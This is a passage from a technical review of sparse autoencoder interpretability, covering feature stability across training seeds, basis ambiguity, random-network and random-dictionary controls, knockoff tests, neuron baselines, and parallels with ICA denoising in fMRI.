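Such a comparison is meaningful only if the runs use different seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. A feature that appears in two of those SAEs may therefore look similar in both partly because they shared a seed.

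Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses. Their experiments show that one run doesn't give such a list. The experiments don't determine whether an unmatched feature's information is missing from the other SAE or present in a different form.

### How often each feature reappears

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined that question with many more runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, up to 64 of which could be active per token. For each feature in one reference SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's. The feature's reappearance rate is this count divided by 95.

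The average rate was about 0.75. Roughly half of the features were stable (they reappeared in at least 95% of runs), and about a tenth were unstable (they reappeared in at most 5%).

An average rate of 0.75 means that two runs typically share three quarters of their features, compared with 42% in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment. The two figures come from different language models and different parts of the network. Gerasimov and colleagues' test is also easier to pass, because it does not require the encoder vectors to match. For example, Zhang and Wang's pair of features for "the" and "whose" would pass it but fail Paulo and Belrose's test, because only the two features' decoder vectors are similar.

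The 0.7 threshold is also partly arbitrary, since it allows vectors to be up to 46 degrees apart. Matches by chance are very unlikely at this threshold, because two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04. Raising the threshold reduced the share of stable features for every type of SAE but didn't change which types were more stable.

Stable features contributed more to reconstruction and next-token prediction than unstable ones. The researchers removed N random stable features from the reconstruction and, separately, 4N random unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because these are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable features. At those rates, the unstable group accounts for about 1.6 times as many activations as the stable group. Removing it still reduced explained variance only slightly,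 while removing the stable group reduced it much more. Next-token prediction followed the same pattern when the researchers put the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2.

The descriptions of stable and unstable features also differed. Among features whose descriptions scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable group and 32.0% of the stable group. A typical unstable feature responds to "Tor" at the start of words, and a typical stable one responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. A language model can usually predict a feature's stability from its description.

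A feature for a word fragment may be genuine, since a language model has to track spelling. But there are many fragments, most of them rare, and each has little effect on the reconstruction error. Training can therefore divide them among features in different ways with about the same error.

### The same space with different axes

Two SAEs can represent the same information and still fail a feature-by-feature comparison. Suppose each uses two features to cover the same plane, with vectors at 0 and 90 degrees in one SAE and at 50 and 140 degrees in the other. The vector at 0 degrees is 50 degrees from its nearest counterpart, so their cosine similarity is 0.64, which fails the 0.7 test.

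The vector at 90 degrees does find a match, because it is only 40 degrees from the one at 50. With more dimensions, every match can fail. Let one SAE have four features along the axes of a four-dimensional space, and let the other have these:

- (½, ½, ½, ½)
- (½, ½, −½, −½)
- (½, −½, ½, −½)
- (½, −½, −½, ½)

Each of these vectors has a similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 to every axis, so no feature in either SAE has a match in the other, even though both sets span the same space. This is basis ambiguity, where the data determine a region of activation space but not the individual directions (the basis) that describe it.

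The same ambiguity explains why ICA can't separate Gaussian sources from one another. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent Gaussian sources with a mean of zero and equal variance, and rotate them by any angle θ:

u = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ

v = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ

The joint probability of s₁ and s₂ depends only on s₁² + s₂², which equals u² + v². So u and v are also independent and Gaussian, and no test of independence can show which pair is the original. Pendse and colleagues explain that ICA can still identify any non-Gaussian sources in the same data. The Gaussian sources remain mixed, and how they are mixed depends on the run.

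SAE training selects directions for sparsity instead of independence, but the result can be similar. Training should favour a set of directions that lets the SAE use clearly fewer features per token than other sets would. If several sets are about equally sparse, which one the SAE learns may depend on the random seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in their 96 SAEs. They measured effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions a set of vectors fills. Sets of stable features filled about 80% of the 768 dimensions, while equal-sized sets of unstable features filled 59–65%. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features also described another SAE's unstable features nearly as well as that SAE's own main directions did.

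They also trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors. It worked about as well on a new SAE as on the one used for training, with an F1 score of around 0.7. A classifier that called every feature unstable would score about 0.2. So the unstable features tend to occupy the same part of the space in every run.

However, that part has some 450 to 500 dimensions (an effective rank of 59–65%), so these results are much weaker than recovering a particular plane would be. They show that unstable features are not scattered at random, but they don't identify small groups of features that could replace one another.

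A test on artificial data shows the mechanism more directly, and also its limits. The test used 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them confined to a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Even so, the learned features corresponding to those 20 spanned a space that was more similar across runs than expected by chance.

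Rotation within the plane can't fully explain that low rate. If four vectors are spread evenly around a plane, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, which is close enough for a match. Most of the learned features probably also pointed partly outside the plane.

The plane also contained 20 true directions, which the SAEs failed to find. The researchers recovered some of them by subtracting the well-learned features from the data and clustering the remainder. The data therefore contained enough information to favour the true directions, even though SAE training did not favour them over others in the plane.

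### More data and longer training

If features differ because training ended too early or used too little data, more of either should help. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. For Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

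| Training tokens | Shared, ReLU SAE | Shared, BatchTopK SAE | Average shortfall in loss recovered, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% | 0.007 |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% | 0.002 |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% | 0.002 |

"Loss recovered" measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. It is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the reconstruction is no better than setting the activations to zero. By this measure, the BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens were almost as good as those trained on 100 times as many, yet hardly any of the features matched. Checking only the reconstruction would not reveal this.

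The percentages are hard to interpret as absolute values because Ghosh and colleagues compared every small run with the same large run but did not compare two large runs with each other. If two runs on 500 million tokens would share only 30–40% of their features, 28.9% is already close to the maximum.

The runs may also have started from the same random seed. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. In one of those two pairs, the vectors are nearly unrelated and the descriptions also differ. A shared seed would have increased the number of matches, so fully independent runs might agree even less.

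Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features if four conditions hold. The most demanding condition is that all the best possible solutions contain the same features. Basis ambiguity violates it, and more data can't remove a tie between equally good solutions.

The GPT-2 experiments fit this account. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, so insufficient training caused only some of the instability.

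### Stability and correctness

The type of SAE matters as well. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
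| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Stability alone is not enough reason to choose an SAE. Lowering the number of active features made TopK SAEs more stable, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that setting this number too low makes SAEs mix concepts that often occur together. TopK is one of the less stable types here, but it recovered many more true directions than the other types in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues.

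A wrong feature can recur because it lowers the training loss. In the hedging example, the mixed direction had the lowest error, so every well-trained SAE of that size should learn it. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty regardless of the random seed. Repeating the analysis therefore exposes artifacts that depend on the starting point, but not those that the training objective produces.

### Building a dictionary from several runs

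ICASSO and RAICAR combine runs to get better estimates, and Gerasimov and colleagues tried something similar with SAEs. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance rates. They then trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. Its descriptions scored slightly higher, at 0.850 compared with 0.818. It did slightly worse on two tests that remove features to change what a classifier can read from the activations. An SAE built from the least reproducible features did worse than one given the same brief training from random weights.

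A modest number of source SAEs was enough, so the method doesn't require 96 runs, but it still multiplies the compute needed for training. The brief training also made some of the selected features less reproducible. The researchers take this as a sign that less stable directions can help with reconstruction. If they are right, discarding every unstable feature would lose some information about the activations.

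### Defect or arbitrary choice

The evidence from GPT-2 favours the view that many unstable features are arbitrary divisions of something real, because they fall in a similar region in every run and individually contribute little. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature, and their results come mainly from one layer of a small model. Elsewhere, the share of unstable features was 0.5% in one layer of Gemma-2-2B and 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M with a dictionary of 65,536 features.

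An arbitrary choice of axes can still be a defect for someone who wants to interpret individual features. In the artificial data, the SAEs roughly recovered the right region but gave the wrong directions within it, so a label on any one of those directions would have been misleading, though a claim about the whole region might still have been correct.

Repeating the analysis with a different seed matters more for a claim that a particular feature represents a concept than for a claim about reconstruction quality, which hardly depends on the seed. Training a second SAE with a different seed is a reasonable minimum check on a claim about a particular feature. A feature that reappears in only 5% of runs has a 5% chance of passing this check. Paulo and Belrose also found clearly describable features that were missing from other runs, so the absence of a feature from one dictionary is weak evidence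 that the model doesn't represent the concept.

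## Comparison with random data, random models and random dictionaries

Some results recur in every run because the method would produce them from almost any input. To check for this, researchers run the full analysis on something that can't contain what they are looking for, such as random data or an untrained network. If they get a similar result, the original result is weak evidence of a genuine feature.

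### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A type of analysis standard at the time found voxels that significantly predicted the emotional situations. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), the error was failing to correct for multiple comparisons. The analysis tested every voxel separately, so some passed the threshold by chance.

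The dead salmon had no brain activity, but its scan could still contain real signals from the scanner. In Tubiolo and colleagues' study, scans of phantoms showed the multiband artifact, as scans of people did. Scanning a dead subject therefore rules out neural activity as the cause of a result, but not other real causes.

Bennett and colleagues searched for voxels linked to a task rather than decomposing the scan. ICA can also find apparent structure in pure noise, but for a different reason.

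### Spikes and bumps from ICA

Suppose a researcher takes a recording of pure Gaussian noise, reduces its T time points to K patterns, and runs ICA to find independent time courses. There are no sources to recover, but the algorithm still searches for the combination of patterns whose values have the least bell-shaped distribution. If K is large compared with T, it can choose weights that make the patterns add up at a single time point and nearly cancel everywhere else, producing a component that is almost flat except for one spike.

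One measure that FastICA can maximise is kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for heavy tails. The weights that best reproduce a spike at a chosen time point give it a height of about √K standard deviations, and the component's kurtosis is then about

K²/T + 3(1 − K/T)²

With 20 patterns and 100 time points, this comes to 5.9, so pure noise appears to contain a strong source. With 800 time points, as in Golestani and Chen's rule of thumb for temporal ICA, it falls to only 3.4. Because the first term contains K², doubling the number of components requires about four times as much data. Spatial ICA is less vulnerable because it has far more samples.

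Real recordings usually change slowly, so neighbouring time points have similar values. Smooth patterns can't add up to a spike at one point, so ICA produces a bump instead, a gradual rise and fall. Bumps are more misleading than spikes because they look like a brief response to something. A longer recording also helps less than the formula implies, because neighbouring samples carry much of the same information.

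To check whether a component could be an artifact of this kind, a researcher can run the same ICA on artificial noise with the same length and power spectrum as the real data. Resampling, as in ICASSO, should also expose many spikes, because a spike can't reappear if the resampled data leave out its time point.

### The salmon argument in interpretability

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term "dead salmon" for any case in which an analysis produces an explanation even though the system lacks the relevant mechanism. Its example is BERT, an early Google language model, with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and found several patterns in its activations that correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. They deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect these correlations to survive a correction.

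A probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons would not remove this result, because a random network scrambles its input but still passes on information about which words the input contained.

The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with B random versions of it. If n of them score at least as high as the trained network,

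p = (1 + n) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The researchers used 100 random versions of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment clearly better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. The test found no significant gain from training in the other layers, but they may still contain the information.

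The choice of what to randomise also matters. In a test on Pythia-160M, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors the model assigns to its input tokens, and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers did better than the random ones. Someone who compared the trained model only with guessing would have credited its layers with information that was mostly in the embeddings.

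*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) also refers to the salmon in its title but addresses a different problem. It reports that SAEs trained only on medical text explained up to 20% more variance than Google's general-purpose SAEs. More complete reconstruction is useful, but showing that the individual features are meaningful would still require a random control.

### Randomising the network

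Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this kind of control to SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and trained SAEs on five versions:

- the trained model
- the model at the very start of its training
- a model with random weights that match the average and spread of the trained ones
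- the same random model, but with the trained token embeddings
- a noise control, in which every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector

A language model then described 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted the features' activations. Scores for the noise control were close to chance. Scores for the other random versions were much closer to those for the trained model. The two sets of scores overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models.

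The noise control failed because it removed something that the other random models kept. A model with random weights still gives the word "small" the same starting vector each time, so the token's identity is a real source in its activations. Random layers needn't destroy it. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions plus noise, x = Dz + e, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + We

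The sparse strengths z stay the same even though the directions change. A real network also has non-linear steps, but in Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, passing word vectors through a small random network made them easier to reconstruct sparsely.

For example, one feature in layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-weight model is active on "trainers", whether the word refers to tennis coaches, training simulators or shoes. Another feature, in a random model, is active on "Stark" in the names of a town, a company and the character Tony Stark. The description of this second feature is wrong, because it is about people with authority over something.

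The researchers measured this pattern by calculating the entropy of each feature's activations across different tokens. Entropy is zero if a feature is active on only one token and rises as its activations spread over more. In the trained model, average entropy increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models it tended to stay lower, and features that were active on many tokens had poor descriptions, whereas the trained model had some with accurate descriptions.

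So the average score hides a difference that is visible in individual features. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, only that a high average score is not evidence that they do. Nor are all the random models' features fitting artifacts. A feature for "trainers" can correctly recover a source in the input, although it can't reflect anything the model learned.

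Heap and colleagues cite two other comparisons that did distinguish trained models from random ones. In an Anthropic study of one-layer models, description scores differed between the two, and in a study of chess models, SAEs found much more meaningful structure after training. Heap and colleagues argue that chess is a special case because useful chess concepts needn't be rare, whereas most words and many concepts in language are. Chess concepts may also be a harder test because a single input token rarely reveals them.

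Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed that SAEs trained on a random GPT-2 can get high description scores, but found that their features did not recur across seeds. They could therefore tell the random model from the trained one by the stability of the features, but not by the description scores.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches the raw entries of activations for features instead of training a dictionary. Its scores are AUCs, for which 0.5 is chance:

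| Model | Trained | Random | Random results at 0.75 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

An unsupervised search of the random models produced one candidate feature, which grouped "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". The search seems less prone to false positives because it requires a feature's tokens to have something in common, so a feature for a single word does not qualify. The study used only one random version of each model, so by the formula above, no single comparison could have a p-value below 0.5, although the three models agree.

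### Randomising the dictionary

Even with a trained language model, a feature may owe its good score to the structure of the activations rather than to anything SAE training found. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by keeping the language model intact and restricting the SAE in one of three ways:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors stay at their random starting values, but the encoder learns.
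- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder vectors stay random, but the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

They report that these SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on automatic interpretation, probing (0.69 compared with 0.72) and editing (0.73 compared with 0.72). The probing test trains a classifier on the one feature that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it. The editing test tries to change one fact without disturbing others. For example, it transfers feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

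No single restricted SAE achieved all three results. These are the scores for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features per token:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, best feature | Probing, best five | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
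| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing score of 0.69 and the editing score of 0.73 come from different decoders. The first is from the frozen decoder, which was poor at editing, and the second is from the soft-frozen decoder, which was worse at probing. Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing test, so 0.66 is only 0.16 above chance, compared with 0.22 for a score of 0.72.

Across three layers from two language models, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. With only three runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons don't show that the two kinds of SAE were equal. The evidence supports the narrower claim that an SAE can achieve most of its performance on these tests without a fully learned dictionary.

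Of the three layers, only layer 12 of Gemma gives informative results on the editing test. The test's score averages the success of the intended change with the preservation of other facts, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54. One restricted SAE on Llama had zero explained variance and performed at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the fully trained version.

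The probing results are easier to explain because the test chooses the best of 73,728 features, and some random ones will correlate with almost any concept. A random encoder vector is also applied to real activations, so if the language model gives similar texts similar activations, the texts that score highest in a random direction may well share a theme. Roughly 30% of the features from the frozen-encoder BatchTopK SAE had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

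In Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data, most SAE types missed over 90% of the true directions. This is more direct evidence that an SAE can score well even when its features are wrong. TopK did best both in that test and on SynthSAEBench, whose artificial features are correlated. On SynthSAEBench with 20 active features, the average similarity between a true direction and its closest learned one was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31–0.44 for the others.

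On real activations, restricted TopK SAEs also came close to the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage was due to the simplified artificial data. That doesn't follow, because by their own argument the tests on real activations can't show which SAE has found the right features.

### What a soft-frozen decoder can still learn

A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a decoder vector to turn by 37 degrees. If r is its random starting direction, the final direction can be

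d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at a right angle to r, which training is free to choose. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random vector typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with any given direction. A soft-frozen vector can reach about 0.6, or 30 times as much.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction has less than a 10⁻³¹⁵ chance of lying within 37 degrees of any random starting vector. They conclude that the SAE must succeed through "vanishingly small adjustments". But the calculation rules out only close matches, not substantial partial ones.

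Several features together can also match a true direction much better than any one of them does. Suppose ten soft-frozen features each have a similarity of 0.6 to the same true direction f, and their random parts are at right angles to f and to one another. If all ten are equally active, their sum contains 6 units of f and about 2.5 units of random remainder, since 0.8 × √10 ≈ 2.5. The sum's similarity to f is therefore 0.92. This might help explain the good editing scores, because the editing test can transfer many features together.

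The encoder can still learn when each feature should be active. The automatic interpretation score is based only on those activations, so the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE's 0.88 reflects what the encoder learned and is not the score of a random set of features.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. Adding their fully frozen decoder with the same type of random start gives this sequence:

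| Minimum similarity to start | Largest angle | Explained variance | Probing, best feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | any | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Allowing the vectors to turn by up to 18 degrees raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68. The decoder's learning therefore matters a great deal, even when most of each vector stays random. Probing scores barely change with this limit on rotation, so Korznikov and colleagues' criticism is strongest for that test.

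They tried the soft-frozen version because, in an ordinary JumpReLU SAE, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most decoder vectors were still close to their random starting directions. If many vectors stay close to those directions, part of their learned direction comes from the random seed, which would contribute to the differences between runs.

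### Randomising the association

Researchers often look for features linked to a concept, such as positive sentiment. Even if none of 16,384 features were linked to it, testing them all at p = 0.01 should produce about 164 hits by chance. If 100 features are linked and the test detects 80 of them, the other 16,284 add about 163 false hits, so about two thirds of all hits are false.

Requiring p < 0.01/16,384, or about 0.0000006, makes even one false hit unlikely but misses weaker links. Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of hits that are false. Shuffling the labels shows how many hits chance alone produces, but it breaks every feature's link to the labels at once, so it can't show whether a feature adds anything beyond the features it correlates with.

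Model-X knockoffs are designed for that question. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features as the original but is generated without using the labels. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to SAEs in four steps:

1. Generate a knockoff for each feature.
2. Train one classifier on the features and their knockoffs together.
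3. For each feature, calculate W, the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
4. Keep the features with W ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest threshold that satisfies the inequality below.

(1 + number with W ≤ −τ) / (number with W ≥ τ) ≤ q

If a feature adds nothing, it is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of large negative values of W therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. For example, if 40 features have W above 0.2 and three have W below −0.2, the ratio is (3 + 1)/40 = 0.1, which meets a limit of q = 0.1.

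Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features of a 32,768-feature SAE on Pythia-70M for a link with sentiment, using 4,096 film-review sentences. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 of them. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features examined carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

The second half of that conclusion is too strong. A feature for place names may be genuine and have nothing to do with sentiment. The method can also reject a feature that does carry sentiment if another feature carries the same information, which could well happen because SAEs contain many near-duplicates. When features are strongly correlated, this way of generating knockoffs also makes every knockoff almost identical to its original, which leaves little difference to measure.

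The limit on false discoveries depends on the knockoffs matching the features' true distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian model, but SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. A classifier could treat a feature and its knockoff differently for that reason alone. The 10% limit is therefore approximate, and the study doesn't check it on data with known answers. The test also left out the 32,256 less active features, which include most of the rare ones.

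### Individual neurons as a comparison

A language model's own neurons can serve as a baseline that requires no learned dictionary. Each layer of the model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which computes thousands of intermediate values called neurons. The model learns each neuron's input and output weights during its own training.

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. More recent work is more favourable to neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,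 Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This is compatible with the older example, because a neuron can respond to cats in one image and cars in another without contributing both together.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons directly with dictionary features. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. The researchers counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. They also split each neuron in two by the sign of its activation.

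In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features ranged from 6% of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37% in the largest. Because they activate much more often than other features, they accounted for 58–83% of all feature activations. They were much less common in early layers.

Neuron features were also far more reproducible. In transcoders with about 32,000 features, about 94% of neuron features closely matched a feature from a run with another seed, compared with about 9% of the rest. The other features also stayed closer to their random starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neuron features may be the only consistent structure related to neurons that transcoders learn. In their largest transcoder, however, about half of the features that recurred across seeds matched no neuron.

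Neurons, used as a baseline, equalled or beat the transcoders in all eight comparisons on a standard set of probing tasks. On 1,500 specific two-word phrases, neurons still averaged an AUC of 0.988. But the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron almost never contained the phrase, whereas for transcoder features it did in 76% of cases. A probe can therefore score almost perfectly using a unit that mainly represents something else.

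The comparison also involves some fitting. Keeping only the most active neurons badly disrupted the language model's predictions until the researchers trained a linear correction. With the correction, the neurons preserved the predictions better than transcoders did, although they still reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Much of the transcoders' advantage in reconstruction may therefore have little effect on the model's predictions.

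### Applying the controls to a single feature

Most of these studies compare averages, but a researcher usually wants to know about one feature. The controls answer different questions about it:

| Control | What a clear pass makes unlikely | What could still be wrong | Why a genuine feature might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | the score comes only from the input and the network's design | SAE training mixed several sources, or the label is false | it represents a single token, as many random-network features do |
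| Random dictionary | any large dictionary would contain a feature this good | training favours a mixture, as in absorption and hedging | the test rewards random features almost as much |
| Shuffled labels or knockoffs | the link with the label is due to chance | the model doesn't use the feature, or the link has another cause | it is rare, or another feature carries the same information |
| Matching neuron | dictionary training invented the unit | the neuron has several roles, or the label is false | the model spreads the concept over many neurons |

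A random network or dictionary has no counterpart to a particular trained feature, so the researcher has to compare that feature with the whole range of random ones. Suppose the trained feature's description scores 0.92, and 30 of 1,000 features from SAEs trained on random networks score at least as high. If each random feature counts as one draw, the p-value is 31/1,001, or about 0.03.

That calculation is valid only if the researcher chose the feature before seeing the scores. If the researcher chose it because it scored highest of 16,384 features, it should be compared with the best feature from each random SAE of the same size. A p-value below 0.05 would then require at least 20 random SAEs, none of which contains a feature that scores as high.

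## What removing a component costs

Imaging researchers remove noise components to clean a scan, while interpretability researchers remove a feature mainly to test whether the model uses it. In both cases, the result depends on what else the method removes along with the component.

### Full and soft regression

Spatial ICA makes the maps independent but lets the time courses correlate. Noise and signal often overlap in time, for instance when someone moves their head at every button press. Griffanti and colleagues compared two ways of handling this overlap.

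Full regression, which they call "aggressive", removes everything that the noise time courses could explain:

Y_clean = Y − C(C⁺Y)

The columns of C are the time courses of the noise components and 24 head-motion series. C⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of C, so C(C⁺Y) is the least-squares fit of these columns to the data, Y.

Soft regression lets signal and noise components compete to explain the data:

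1. Regress the 24 motion series fully out of the data and out of every component's time course. Call the results Yₘ and A.
2. Fit the data with all the time courses at once, B = A⁺Yₘ.
3. Subtract only the noise part, Y_clean = Yₘ − A_noise B_noise.

Suppose a signal s and a noise n each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5, and a voxel records s + n. Full regression fits the voxel with n alone, which gives a coefficient of 1.5 instead of 1 because n correlates with s. Subtracting 1.5n leaves s − 0.5n, which has a variance of 0.75, so full regression removes 25% of the signal's variance. Soft regression fits s and n together, which gives a coefficient of 1 for each, and then subtracts n, leaving all of s.

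Soft regression protects the signal only if ICA has separated signal from noise properly. If the data are n + s (noise plus signal) but the noise component's time course is n + 0.3s, the fit gives the noise component a coefficient of 1 and the signal component only 0.7. Subtracting the noise component then leaves 0.7s, which has about half of the signal's variance. Soft regression also doesn't protect neural activity that no signal component captures.

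Full regression also removes signal unrelated to the noise, because a large enough set of time courses will match part of any signal by chance. If the images were independent samples, k unrelated time courses would on average remove k/T of a signal's variance from a scan of T images. Griffanti and colleagues' standard scans had 200 images, and the classifier marked about 57 components as noise. Adding the 24 motion series gives about 81 time courses, or 41% of the number of images. For the accelerated scans, the figure is 29%. These percentages are rough guides because neighbouring images are not independent, but they show why cleaning removes a smaller share of the unrelated signal when a scan has more images. After cleaning, the standard scans had too few independent time points (degrees of freedom) left for an analysis with 100 group maps.

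### Signal loss in fMRI

Griffanti and colleagues tested soft and full regression on 53 older adults, each scanned with both sequences. Either form reduced the amplitude of the network time courses by almost half. Soft regression removed mainly high frequencies, while full regression also greatly reduced the slow fluctuations where neural signal should lie. Relative to thermal noise, the slow fluctuations were strongest after soft regression. The researchers therefore recommend soft regression, and the Human Connectome Project adopted it.

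Those spectra support soft regression more strongly than the brain maps do. The group maps from soft and full regression differed by less than 0.01 in their average correlation with reference maps. Even in the spectra, some of the slow power that full regression removed may have been vascular or aliased noise. When the researchers measured connectivity with ordinary correlations, full regression generally made people's networks more alike. With partial correlations and 100 group maps, soft regression achieved almost all of the improvement.

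In task studies, researchers know when a response should occur, so lost signal is easier to notice. Van Schuerbeek (2022), in *The optimized combination of aCompCor and ICA-AROMA*, used scans of 28 people imagining events in their own future. With the same components labelled as noise, 8,723 voxels showed a significant response after full regression and 14,890 after soft regression. About a fifth of the voxels found after full regression were not significant after soft regression. Van Schuerbeek suggests that full regression had removed part of the response. That is plausible, but soft regression also leaves more noise in the data, so some of the extra voxels could be false positives.

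The risk is greatest when noise follows the task. *Impact of multi echo ICA modeling decisions on motor task fMRI analysis* describes a study by Moia and colleagues in which participants' head movements closely followed a breath-holding task. The paper reports that a conservative method of removing the rejected components gave the most reliable estimates of the vascular response.

It also matters which components are removed. In *Denoising task-related fMRI*, Hoeppli, Garenfeld and colleagues (2023) compared cleaning methods on data from 101 people who felt painful heat and heard sounds. Painful heat can change the state of the whole body, so physiological noise may vary with the task. For the heat data, they found that FIX kept more signal than AROMA while removing only slightly less noise. FIX also kept more signal than two versions of CompCor, which regresses out the main fluctuations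 of regions or voxels expected to contain mostly noise.

*A comparison of multiband and multiband multiecho gradient‐echo EPI for task fMRI*, however, found no significant gain from FIX and warns that the lost degrees of freedom can reduce sensitivity. FIX may have had little to improve because the study's statistical model already allowed for noise that persists from one image to the next.

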